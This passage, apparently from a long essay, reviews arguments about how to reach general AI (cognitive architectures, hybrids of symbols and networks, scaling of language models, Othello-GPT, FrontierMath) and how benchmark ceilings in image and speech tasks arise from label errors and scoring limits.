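The comparison with the brain has a problem, because evolution could only preserve brains that were useful at every stage. Goertzel could reply that a mouse's brain is a complete, smaller brain with its own perception, memory, attention and goals, rather than two thirds of a human one. If so, engineers should be able to build crude versions of all ten components and get modest ability across many fields. Goertzel seems to expect something similar. On a page from IIIM, an Icelandic research institute, he conjectures that integrating many components in a suitable environment can produce "robust childlike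 intelligence". People would recognise a system that learned as broadly as a child long before it matched an adult.

Researchers could also test synergy without the complete system, by connecting two processes and counting how many more problems they solve together than separately. In 2017 Goertzel wrote that grouping and blending concepts clearly ought to help each other, but that nobody had studied this systematically. This test needs only two components, so the eight missing ones would not explain a negative result.

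One reader of the 2011 post suggested the Hutter Prize as another measure. Goertzel replied that people could make small gains by adjusting existing compressors, that large gains would be extremely hard, and that there might be no feasible progress in between. Another reader, Richard Loosemore, wanted to see how a system had learned each skill, not just whether it had it. Goertzel answered that someone could program all the skills in advance and have the machine reveal them gradually.

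Others suggested testing AI systems on a large collection of tasks. Goertzel objected that the winner would depend on how much weight each task got. He also warned against borrowing tests from psychology, because people who do well on verbal analogies tend to have other useful abilities, but programs that solve them may be able to do nothing else.

Researchers still disagree about whether partial progress toward general intelligence can be measured. A survey by Goertzel (2014) concluded that it may be fairly simple to test for human-level intelligence once someone has built it, but that measures of partial progress remain "controversial and problematic". *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) similarly suggests that progress may come in jumps, with no stage at which a system partly works. Google DeepMind takes the opposite view in *Measuring Progress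 Toward AGI* (2026), which divides human cognition into abilities and proposes to evaluate AI systems across all of them. Requiring one system to take every test makes it harder for a narrow program to score well, but it still wouldn't identify a half-built system that scored badly on every test and needed only two more parts.

Goertzel now seems less committed to the stronger assumption. In a 2023 talk that he and his colleagues quote, he said that methods designed with general intelligence in mind are sometimes the best way to solve practical problems, even when time and computing power are short. If so, such methods can beat narrow programs on some tasks, and losing to narrow programs on every task would be a bad sign.

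Goertzel and colleagues describe modest results. Novamente, the system OpenCog grew out of, led to research papers and limited practical uses, mostly in language and signal processing. By October 2023, researchers were using MeTTa for early experiments, and one had written a very short program in it for a branch of mathematics in which sets can contain themselves. The developers thought MeTTa still needed a lot of work before it could support human-level AI. These results show that the language can express unusual ideas concisely, but not whether cooperation between processes produces general intelligence.

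### Language models as one component

In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) describes language models as *closed-scope* AI. A chess program is narrow because it can only play chess. In his view, a language model is also limited to a fixed range of tasks, but it doesn't look narrow because that range covers much of what people have written about on the internet and is wider than any one person's.

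Goertzel argues that human intelligence is more open, noting that a hundred years ago nobody knew how to do many of the tasks people now discuss online. But he is comparing a single trained model with the work of billions of people over a century. Most people never invent a new kind of task, and those who do rely on tools, colleagues and years of experiments.

Goertzel concluded that small improvements to language models were not a viable way to reach human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. He thought any particular ability was fairly likely to have improved at least a little by the time people read his paper, so he based his case on the overall pattern of achievements and errors. He traced many of the models' practical failings to gaps in their basic design. The weaknesses he listed included invented facts, trouble with long chains of reasoning, and a lack of originality.

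His definition makes the forecast fairly easy to check. It covers systems in which a language model uses other software, as long as the model handles most of the task and coordinates the rest. It excludes models with radically new parts, such as one trained together with a large knowledge graph, or one that adjusts its weights in a new way. A coding agent built around a language model is therefore the kind of system he thought would fall short. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 counts against his forecast to some extent, because the benchmark's games are meant to be new to the models. But high scores on one family of games don't amount to human-level intelligence.

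Goertzel thinks language models could be an important component of a larger system. In Hyperon, a model could handle much of the language, serve as one of several long-term memories and suggest actions, but it wouldn't be in charge. Alexey Potapov, one of Hyperon's main developers, compares language models to reflexes or skills that a reasoning system controls. The Darwin Gödel Machine reverses this arrangement, with a language model doing the reasoning and the surrounding software supporting it. Goertzel and colleagues also argue that a working memory needs symbols, because a thinker has to take ideas apart and recombine them freely.

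### Soar, ACT-R and their successors

Other researchers had been combining memory, reasoning and action in one system for decades, a design they call a *cognitive architecture*. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimate that there have been around 300. They examine 84 that had been built and applied, 49 of them still active, and count more than 900 practical projects.

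The best known cognitive architectures are Soar, which Allen Newell helped create, and ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human thinking. Both work mainly with if-then rules that act on symbols. A rule might be "if the goal is coffee and the jug is empty, fill the jug". When Soar's rules don't determine what to do next, it creates a subgoal to decide, and it can store the result as a new rule. Soar searches for the answer with more of its own rules, whereas Goertzel's approach would pass the problem to a different kind of process.

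ACT-R is also meant to model human thought. Researchers who build such models want a program to make the same mistakes as people, so a flawless program can be a bad model. Success by that standard is weak evidence of whether the design would lead to general intelligence.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos write that symbolic systems are good at planning and reasoning but cope less well with perception and a changing world. Soar, for example, had no real system for processing signals from physical sensors, so the makers of Rosie, an agent built on Soar, added one. Most architectures since 2000 have been hybrids that combine symbols with networks or similar methods.

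This history gives only limited support to the idea that general intelligence needs a whole architecture. Only a few of the 84 projects explicitly aimed at general intelligence, among them Soar, ACT-R and Goertzel's design. Individual agents built on an architecture often showed only some of the abilities its designers claimed for it, and it was often unclear whether an ability came from the architecture or from code written for one application. Decades of work produced many integrated systems but no general intelligence. The designers could blame slow computers or a lack of data, and language models later benefited from faster computers and more data.

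Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their review because its methods mostly solved separate practical problems and didn't form a unified framework, but they expected it to play some part in future architectures. They also described a plan from Facebook researchers who thought AI was too complex to build all at once and wanted to start with two abilities, communication and learning. The plan assumes that a system with few abilities can be useful and can grow, which Goertzel and Wigmore doubted.

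### Marcus's combination of networks and symbols

Marcus, who criticised deep learning in the same period, wanted a simpler combination than Goertzel's. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he proposes using neural networks for perceptual tasks, such as recognising syllables and objects, and symbols for abstract reasoning.

He uses "reasoning with symbols" to mean carrying out operations on variables. In the equation *x* = *y* + 2, the variable *y* can stand for any number. Giving it a particular value, such as 5, is called *binding*, and the operation then gives *x* = 7. The equation also works for numbers nobody has tried before. Marcus's networks lacked such a rule when they failed to copy odd numbers.

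Marcus points out that nearly all software works this way. Nobody would make a web browser by training a network on millions of recorded keystrokes and screens. Rules are the better tool for that job, but that doesn't show that programmers have to supply the rules for reasoning. People learn algebra with brains made of neurons, and Marcus argued in a 2001 book that a network could in principle implement variables and binding.

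This leaves two versions of his proposal. In the first, designers have to build the symbolic part. In the second, a system must manipulate symbols in some form but may learn to do so. A trained network that reasoned reliably would refute the first version but could confirm the second.

In *On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums member gleem quotes Marcus as finding it "extraordinarily vindicating" that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic models of the world. If Astra does this, it supports Marcus's view that reasoning benefits from symbols. But if Astra learned in training to write those models, that is also evidence that designers didn't need to build a separate symbolic part.

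### A learned model of the world and a planner

Another group of designs keeps separate modules but lets most of them learn. *A Minimal Architecture for General Cognition* (Gashler, Kindle and Smith, 2015) describes one with three learned models and a planner. The first model turns a camera image into a list of numbers that represents the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. The second predicts how those beliefs will change after a given action. The third rates how desirable the resulting situation would be. The planner keeps a pool of possible plans and improves them by simulated evolution, using the models to predict where each would lead. It carries out the first action of the best plan, then repeats the process.

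One example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose main goal is a clean floor. It sometimes has to stop cleaning to recharge or empty its bag. If it can predict its battery level, it can work out that it needs to stop and recharge, without a specific rule about charging.

Gashler and colleagues also consider a simpler agent, with one network that updates its memory and another that chooses actions. In theory, this design is enough for general cognition, because large enough networks could represent any way of updating beliefs and choosing actions. They reject it because it would be hard to train. A teacher would have to specify the right action in every situation, and the agent could never become better than its teacher. With separate modules, the agent can learn how the world works by watching, and needs a teacher only for its priorities.

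Goertzel accepts that a simpler system could in principle do everything, so his case for a whole architecture is that it makes learning easier. That case is weaker than he suggests, because reinforcement learning can train the simpler agent too. AlphaGo became better than any human teacher partly by playing against itself, even though a reward for winning doesn't specify which move to make. Separate modules may still learn from much less experience, which matters for a robot whose mistakes can break things.

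In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed a larger design of this kind. It has modules for perception, predicting the world, rating situations, short-term memory and choosing actions, and another that configures the rest for each task. The predictions leave out irrelevant details. A driving system needs to predict where the next car will be but not how each leaf on a roadside tree will move. LeCun agrees with Goertzel that intelligence needs several cooperating parts, but his modules are mostly neural networks that can learn together, without Marcus's built-in symbols.

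Goertzel's 2023 paper quotes LeCun as calling language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, LeCun still considered them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026. That judgement needs separate evidence, because even if a world model and a planner turn out to be an excellent design, language models might reach the same abilities another way, or learn to predict and plan without separate modules for either.

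## The argument that predicting text is enough

Goertzel and LeCun expect designers to decide which parts a general intelligence needs. Other researchers think a network trained to predict enough text can develop whatever it needs by itself, because reasoning improves the predictions.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in a March 2023 interview, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the culprit. A network that has learned only which words tend to appear together could guess any of the characters, but one that has followed the clues is more likely to predict the right name. Sutskever concludes that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands the text.

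Sutskever describes text as "a projection of the world". What people write depends on what has happened to them, what they want and how things work, so a network that predicts their writing well has to represent some of those causes. For example, networks trained only on text, without any images, still learn that red is more like orange than like blue. Sutskever thinks such facts show up in text only gradually. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, which might not be enough to learn these facts from words alone, but a network can be trained on trillions.

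The detective story shows that reasoning would help with prediction, but not that training will produce it. The culprit's name is one word in a whole novel, so predicting it correctly hardly changes the total loss. A network can also guess the name from conventions of the genre, such as making the culprit someone the reader has no reason to suspect. Supporters therefore need to explain how training moves a network from such shortcuts to reasoning.

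### From spelling to reasoning

The writer Gwern Branwen (2020) offers an explanation in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He describes what a network has to learn as its loss falls, with rough figures:

| Loss in bits per character | What the network has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
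| Just under 3 | Which words appear near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough about word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | How to predict text as well as a person |

The early gains are large and easy. Near the end, the remaining errors include predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or mentioning that a character is alive ten sentences after his death. Each error adds only a tiny fraction of a bit per character to the loss, but the easier gains are gone, so the network has to keep track of causes, intentions and the steps of an argument to improve further.

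A network could also reduce its loss by memorising, but Branwen argues that this stops working when the data are varied enough. For example, a table of answers for adding two three-digit numbers needs 810,000 entries, while the method taught in schools needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. The table is easier to learn when there are only a few hundred examples. As the number of examples grows, the table takes up too much of the network and still fails on any sum it doesn't contain, so the school method eventually gives better predictions. On this account, Marcus's networks failed to copy odd numbers because nothing in their training favoured the general rule over the shortcut.

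Branwen had long found the argument unconvincing. He thought it resembled a magic trick, and compared it to AIXI, which also solves every problem in theory. He thought that learning to reason might require more text than exists, that the network might use all its capacity on facts and phrasing, or that abstraction might need a different architecture. He changed his mind after seeing the results, especially those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

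In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a historical reason to expect simple methods to win. He sees a pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes the program. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that did much more computation beat them. Sutton gives similar examples from chess, Go and vision. He recommends building in only general methods for finding knowledge, and says search and learning are the two that seem to keep improving with more computing power.

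This history is a warning against designing the parts of a mind by hand, but it is little help in choosing which task to train on. Two of Sutton's four examples are speech recognition and vision, where more computing power produced excellent recognition programs without general reasoning. His ending could even count against language models, because he wants agents that can discover things as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered, and human writing is full of those discoveries.

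Branwen distinguishes a strong and a weak scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, which OpenAI bet on, once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they only need to train larger networks on more data. Complex abilities will then appear because they are the easiest way to do well on everything at once. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind in 2020, researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, though each part can be scaled up.

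### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws

GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. Both are *Transformers*, networks that predict the next word by combining information from the earlier words most relevant to it, and both were trained on internet text. Branwen stresses how little OpenAI had added besides the extra weights. GPT-3's design dated from 2018, and its training data would have fitted on a laptop.

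Surprisingly, GPT-3 could infer a task from a few examples in its prompt. A user could type "sea: mer, bread: pain, moon:" and expect the model to continue with "lune". The model had no special training in translation, and its weights didn't change while it processed the prompt. In the same way, it could do some arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and answer SAT analogy questions.

Predicting text rewards this ability because documents often contain patterns of their own, such as a glossary, a price list or twenty exercises of the same type. A network that infers the pattern from the first few lines predicts the rest better than one that treats every line as new. Schmidhuber had wanted systems that learn how to learn, and GPT-3 had developed a simple form of this without anyone designing it. It was much more limited than what he had in mind, since the model couldn't change its training procedure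 and kept nothing from the prompt afterwards.

OpenAI's researchers had also found *scaling laws*, smooth curves that relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Branwen uses this one for GPT-3:

$$L = 2.57\times C^{-0.048}$$

Here *L* is the average loss on each piece of text, and *C* is the computing power spent on training, in units of a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. The loss falls predictably but slowly as computing power increases. Ten times as much computing power reduces it by about 10%, and a thousand times as much reduces it by 28%. Halving the loss would take almost two million times as much.

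Branwen writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have mixed two units. His GPT-2 figure is in bits, while OpenAI's formula uses natural logarithms. In the formula's units, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the reduction was closer to a quarter. If anything, this strengthens his point that a modest improvement in prediction can bring a large change in what a model can do.

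The scaling laws predict a model's loss but not its abilities. Branwen wrote that he didn't know what a further reduction of about 30% in loss would bring, and knew of nobody who did. According to *the scaling inconsistency*, OpenAI found the same patterns in networks trained on images and mathematics problems. A smooth fall in loss is therefore not in itself a sign of reasoning, because it also occurs when a network learns to predict pixels.

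*larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical essay from the same period, predicted that models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that this would remain weak compared with their other abilities and "little will come of it". In 2023 Sutskever conceded that GPT-4's reasoning still lagged behind some of its other abilities. He thought asking a model to think out loud helped a lot, and that the main obstacle was reliability.

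### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

A model's answers don't reveal whether it has learned how something works or only which words usually come next, so some researchers have looked inside the models. Before the first GPT, OpenAI researchers trained an LSTM to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Sutskever said this finding greatly influenced the company's thinking. But reviews contain words like "great" and "broken", so the unit may have done little more than count them.

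Kenneth Li and colleagues used the board game Othello for a cleaner test in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves such as "D3, C5, D6" shows where players put discs, but not what colour each disc is afterwards. Someone reading the list has to work out the position to know which moves are legal.

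The researchers trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move from lists of moves in a board game. It never saw a board or the rules. In one of the data sets, a program chose every move at random from the legal ones, so those lists contained no strategy. The network almost always predicted legal moves, even after an opening the researchers had removed from the training data.

They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a *probe*, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was far more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activity to change the colour of a disc. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using an internal record of the position.

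Li's probes needed an extra layer to detect black and white discs well. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than its colour. A much simpler probe could read the board using this distinction.

Other work raised doubts about how the network fills in the record. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) presented evidence that the network combines many small rules, each covering a particular arrangement of a few squares, instead of applying one general procedure. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a related problem in 2024 with a network trained on directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave good directions, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist, and it did worse when the researchers added detours.

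Next-item prediction can therefore produce a usable record of something the data never describe, but that record may be a patchwork that fails in unusual cases. Othello is also easy to learn because its rules are exact and a computer can generate as many games as needed. The network learned only which moves are legal, so the experiment didn't test planning.

### Results on research mathematics

Difficult mathematics gives a more direct test of reasoning. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems, and its hardest level, Tier 4, is research-level mathematics. When Tier 4 was new in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro then solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves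 math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. On this version GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Part of the jump from 38% to 75% may come from the corrections, because a correct answer gets no credit when the answer key is wrong.

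OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which might have given its models an unfair advantage, but the scores show no sign of one. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, and leaked answers would have produced one in the opposite direction. Epoch AI doesn't publish the problems, but it allows web searches because looking up papers is part of mathematical work.

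Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (October 2026) compares AI's results in mathematics about five years apart. In the earlier case, OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a set of school problems, while children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. By autumn 2026, the company was reporting that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics, and then several hundred other open problems. OpenAI has warned that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

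A newer benchmark should make such claims easier to check. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found before it was trained.

These results are strong evidence that neural networks can reason on some tasks, but much weaker evidence that predicting text is enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Mathematics also suits training by reward, since a computer can often check an answer.

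### Whether text is a narrow task

People who doubt that speech and image tasks lead to reasoning can accept all these results. Text records people's arguments, proofs and plans, while a photograph of a cat doesn't record anyone's thinking. Text prediction also starts and ends with symbols, so it isn't an interface-level task. On this view, language models learned to reason because their training data were full of reasoning, and their success doesn't affect the argument about speech and images. Hutter made a similar distinction when he excluded pictures and sound from his compression prize.

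Supporters can reply that text prediction looked narrow too. Before 2019, language modelling was mostly a component of systems for speech recognition and translation. A traditional speech recogniser looks for the words *W* that best account for a recording *A*:

$$\hat{W}=\arg\max_W\;P(A\mid W)\,P(W)$$

The first probability is how likely the sound is if the speaker said those words. The second, which comes from a language model, is how likely anyone is to say those words. "The baker ran out of flour" and "The baker ran out of flower" sound the same, so the first probability can't separate them, but the language model gives "flour" a higher probability. A table of how often short sequences of words occur is usually enough to make this choice. Few people thought such a component could lead to general intelligence. Sutskever recalls that the hard part was realising that training a network to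 predict the next piece of text was worth doing.

This history is a good reason to distrust confident judgements about which tasks are narrow, including that text was always an exception. But it doesn't show that people were wrong to call speech and image recognition narrow. Recognisers used language modelling only to choose between a few similar candidates, which is a narrow use, but its subject matter was always broad because people write about everything. Researchers once considered translation AI-complete for the same reason. Attaching one of a thousand labels to a photograph is narrow in both use and subject matter.

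The objection is therefore a sound defence of the task claim. Progress with text shows that a network can learn to reason when its task rewards reasoning, but it doesn't show that labelling photographs or transcribing speech rewards reasoning enough. The objection doesn't defend Marcus's broader doubts about the method, because those doubts apply to text as much as to images.

Li's network, Othello-GPT, also weakens the idea that networks can only copy thoughts that someone has written down. It learned to keep track of the board from random lists of moves, which contain nobody's thoughts about the board. But the moves were already symbols that followed exact rules, so the result may not extend to raw sound or images.

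### Skills added one at a time

Another objection is that predicting text doesn't produce general ability, even though text is a rich source. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng writes that language models cover so many subjects because the public web does. Once developers had used nearly all the open information on the web, progress took more work. To improve a model in one programming language or one area of medicine, they may have to find or generate data on it, remove duplicates and poor text, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for it to practise in. People generalise to a far wider range of tasks after much less reading and practice.

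If Ng is right, some of what looks like general reasoning is a large collection of separately trained skills. But training on many separate tasks can lead to generalisation. Branwen mentions that programs trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands of levels began to cope with new ones. Ng also expects piecemeal improvements to keep progress rapid, helped by the limited generalisation that models show.

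*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) bases its case mainly on how inefficiently AI learns. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice. By this estimate, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Some leading players also suspect that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because they learned to exploit its weaknesses over repeated games, while it could not adapt to them. The essay adds that many skills leave too few records for AI to learn from at this rate. Almost all psychotherapy sessions, for example, go unrecorded for privacy reasons.

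AlphaStar is a poor comparison for language models, which can learn a simple task from a few examples in a prompt. The essay's objection that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field is out of date after the mathematical results of 2026. The essay's point about efficiency is harder to dismiss, and Sutskever now makes a similar one. In an early interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he disputed the claim that next-word prediction could never surpass human performance, though he already thought AGI would probably take a somewhat different form. In a later one, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

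Inefficient learning counts heavily against a system under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but not under Legg and Hutter's. Slow training can also produce a fast learner, as evolution did with people, so a model's ability to handle new problems has to be measured on problems unlike those in training, not inferred from how inefficient its pretraining was.

Many researchers doubted in early 2025 that scaling would be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's headline was *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the question covered all current approaches, not only language models.

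About two thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% may also describe only part of the sample. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example. Of those who did, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what is needed for human-level reasoning.

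The survey is evidence of what experts thought before most of the progress on FrontierMath, since the best Tier 4 score four months later was only about 5%. The majority answer may still be right, because the question was about scaling up existing approaches, and developers have changed how they train and use their models as well as scaling them up.

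## Does a perceptual task have a ceiling?

Language models kept improving for years on a single task. The argument against speech and vision assumes that perceptual tasks can't offer this, because progress on them stops mattering at the human level. But a score on such a task can stop rising for several reasons:

- The scale ends. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and a listener who gives marks from 1 to 5 can't give a 6.
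- The judges can no longer tell the machine's output from a person's.
- The labels are wrong or inconsistent, so a better answer doesn't earn a better score.
- There is nothing left to learn from the task, because the system already does everything that the task could reward.

Only the last of these means nothing is left to learn from the task. In the other cases, a network may still be improving, or have a lot left to learn, while its score stays the same.

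### The end of the scale

A program's accuracy can appear to reach a ceiling even while the program keeps eliminating the same share of its remaining mistakes. Suppose the accuracy of a program that labels photographs rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%. On 1,000 photographs, its mistakes fall from 100 to 50 to 25, halving each time, but its accuracy rises by 5 points and then only 2.5. If the halving continues, the next gains will be 1.25 and 0.625 points, and a chart of its accuracy will flatten. This is why Constantin withdrew her claim that image recognition had levelled off.

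The number of mistakes is usually the more useful figure, because it determines how much work is left for the person who corrects them. But it can mislead, because the last 25 mistakes may differ in kind from the first 100, and some of those 25 may not be the program's mistakes.

### Faulty labels in ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and test image recognition. Under its more lenient scoring rule, a program suggests five labels for each photograph and gets credit if the official label is among them. The often-quoted human error rate under this rule is 5.1%. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* explains that this figure comes from a single Stanford graduate student, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 others. An error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images is about 77 mistakes.

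Microsoft researchers reported in 2015 that their program had a lower error rate than the student. By 2020 the best program's error rate was 1.2%, roughly a quarter of the student's, which suggests that human ability is not a natural limit. Under the stricter rule, which allows only one label, the error rate fell from about 40% in 2012 to about 10% in January 2021.

Some of this progress came from matching the official labels more closely, not from recognising objects better. A photograph of a desk may show a laptop, a mug and a lamp but have only one official label. If that label is "laptop", a program that correctly answers "mug" is marked wrong. And if 5% of the labels are wrong, a program that gets every photograph right will score 95%. To score higher, it would have to copy the labellers' habits, as in Ng's example of the cartoon cat.

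In *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, Beyer and colleagues (2020) used a more careful procedure to collect new labels for ImageNet's test photographs. Recent programs' gains were substantially smaller when measured against these labels than against the original ones. Good programs also predicted the new labels better than the original labels did, so the original labels had become a ceiling on measured performance rather than on vision itself. Beyer and colleagues concluded that their procedure had largely corrected the errors and that ImageNet was still a powerful test.

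Programs also had plenty of room to improve on harder photographs. The AI Index describes one collection of natural images that programs consistently get wrong, such as a butterfly on a carpet with a similar texture. Another collection contains ordinary ImageNet photographs altered with 75 kinds of damage, including fog and changes in brightness.

### Human parity on the telephone

Speech recognition has a similar history. Its best-known test uses recorded telephone calls and has two parts, Switchboard (calls between strangers) and CallHome (calls between friends and relatives). The *word error rate* is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. If the reference is "I will see you on Monday" and a program writes "I will see you Sunday", it has left out one word and got another wrong, so its error rate is 2/6,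 or 33%.

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft researchers claimed that their program had matched people at transcribing conversations. To measure human performance, they had professional transcribers work on the recordings as part of their normal workload, with a second listener correcting mistakes. They wanted to measure the transcribers' usual accuracy rather than the best they could achieve. They also cited earlier work on similar recordings, in which the error rate was 9.6% for quick transcription and 4.1% to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription.

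Saon, Kurata and colleagues checked the human error rate for IBM in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Three transcribers listened to the recordings three or four times, and a senior transcriber then corrected their work. The results below include the Microsoft program's scores, as reported in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025).

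| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's program | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's program | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's program was nearly as accurate as the best human transcriber on Switchboard, but made about 50% more errors than the best transcriber on CallHome. The Switchboard test also made the programs look better than they were, because 36 of the 40 people in the test recordings also appeared in the training data. Saon and colleagues called human parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

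The reference transcripts were a bigger problem than the transcribers. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct the transcripts. Most of the corrections undid an automatic step that had expanded every contraction, so that the reference contained "I am" even where the speaker had said "I'm". With the corrected transcripts and some changes to the scoring, the error rate of IBM's latest research program fell from 4.3% to 2.3%. The program's output had not changed, so nearly half of its supposed errors had come from the references and the scoring method.

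Against the same corrected transcripts, the best of four human transcription services had an error rate of 4.3%. People tend to leave out stutters and repeated words, which count as errors, but IBM's program still did slightly better than people when Faria and colleagues ignored omissions. The program had advantages, however. It received the recordings already cut into utterances, its developers had tuned it on the test recordings, and it had already been given speech from most of the speakers. Even so, the results give no sign that progress stopped at the human level. That level is also hard to determine, since estimates of the human error rate on the same recordings were 5.9% in 2016, 5.1% in 2017 and 4.3% in 2022.

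A transcript of a casual conversation can only be checked against another transcript made by a person. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) compared two human transcripts of conversations from the wider Switchboard collection and found that they differed on about 5% of the words. Once a program's error rate falls below that, it is difficult to tell whether the program or the human transcriber made a given mistake.

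### Rating synthetic voices

Speech synthesis doesn't have one right answer, because people can read a sentence aloud well in many ways. Researchers therefore ask listeners to rate recordings, usually from 1 to 5, and average each recording's ratings into a *mean opinion score*.

In *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017), Google's program Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 out of 5, and recordings of the professional speaker whose voice it had learned scored 4.58. At least eight people rated each of the 100 sentences, and the difference was within the margin of error. Since real speech scored well below 5, the practical top of the scale was about 4.6.

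Listeners could still hear a difference when they compared the two versions of a sentence directly, even though that result looks like a ceiling. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Tacotron 2 an average of 0.27 points worse than the recordings, mainly because it occasionally mispronounced a word. In another set of 100 sentences, Shen and colleagues noticed unnatural pitch or emphasis in 23.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *NaturalSpeech*, found the same discrepancy in an older program called VITS. When listeners rated each recording separately, VITS scored 4.49 and real speech scored 4.52, a difference that could easily have been chance. In direct comparisons, VITS scored 0.19 points below real speech, which was very unlikely to be chance. Their own program, NaturalSpeech, scored 4.56 against 4.58 for real speech in the separate ratings, and only 0.01 points lower in the direct comparison.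 Twenty people judged each of 50 sentences. Tan and colleagues define a program as having human-level quality on a set of sentences if there is no statistically significant difference between its scores and those of real recordings.

This definition depends on the recordings and on how many people listen, since a larger test can detect a smaller difference. The judges could exclude recordings in which the human speaker's rhythm was strange. When they didn't exclude any, NaturalSpeech scored 0.09 points higher than the human speaker. A program can hardly be better than a person at sounding like a person, so some of the recordings probably set a low standard.

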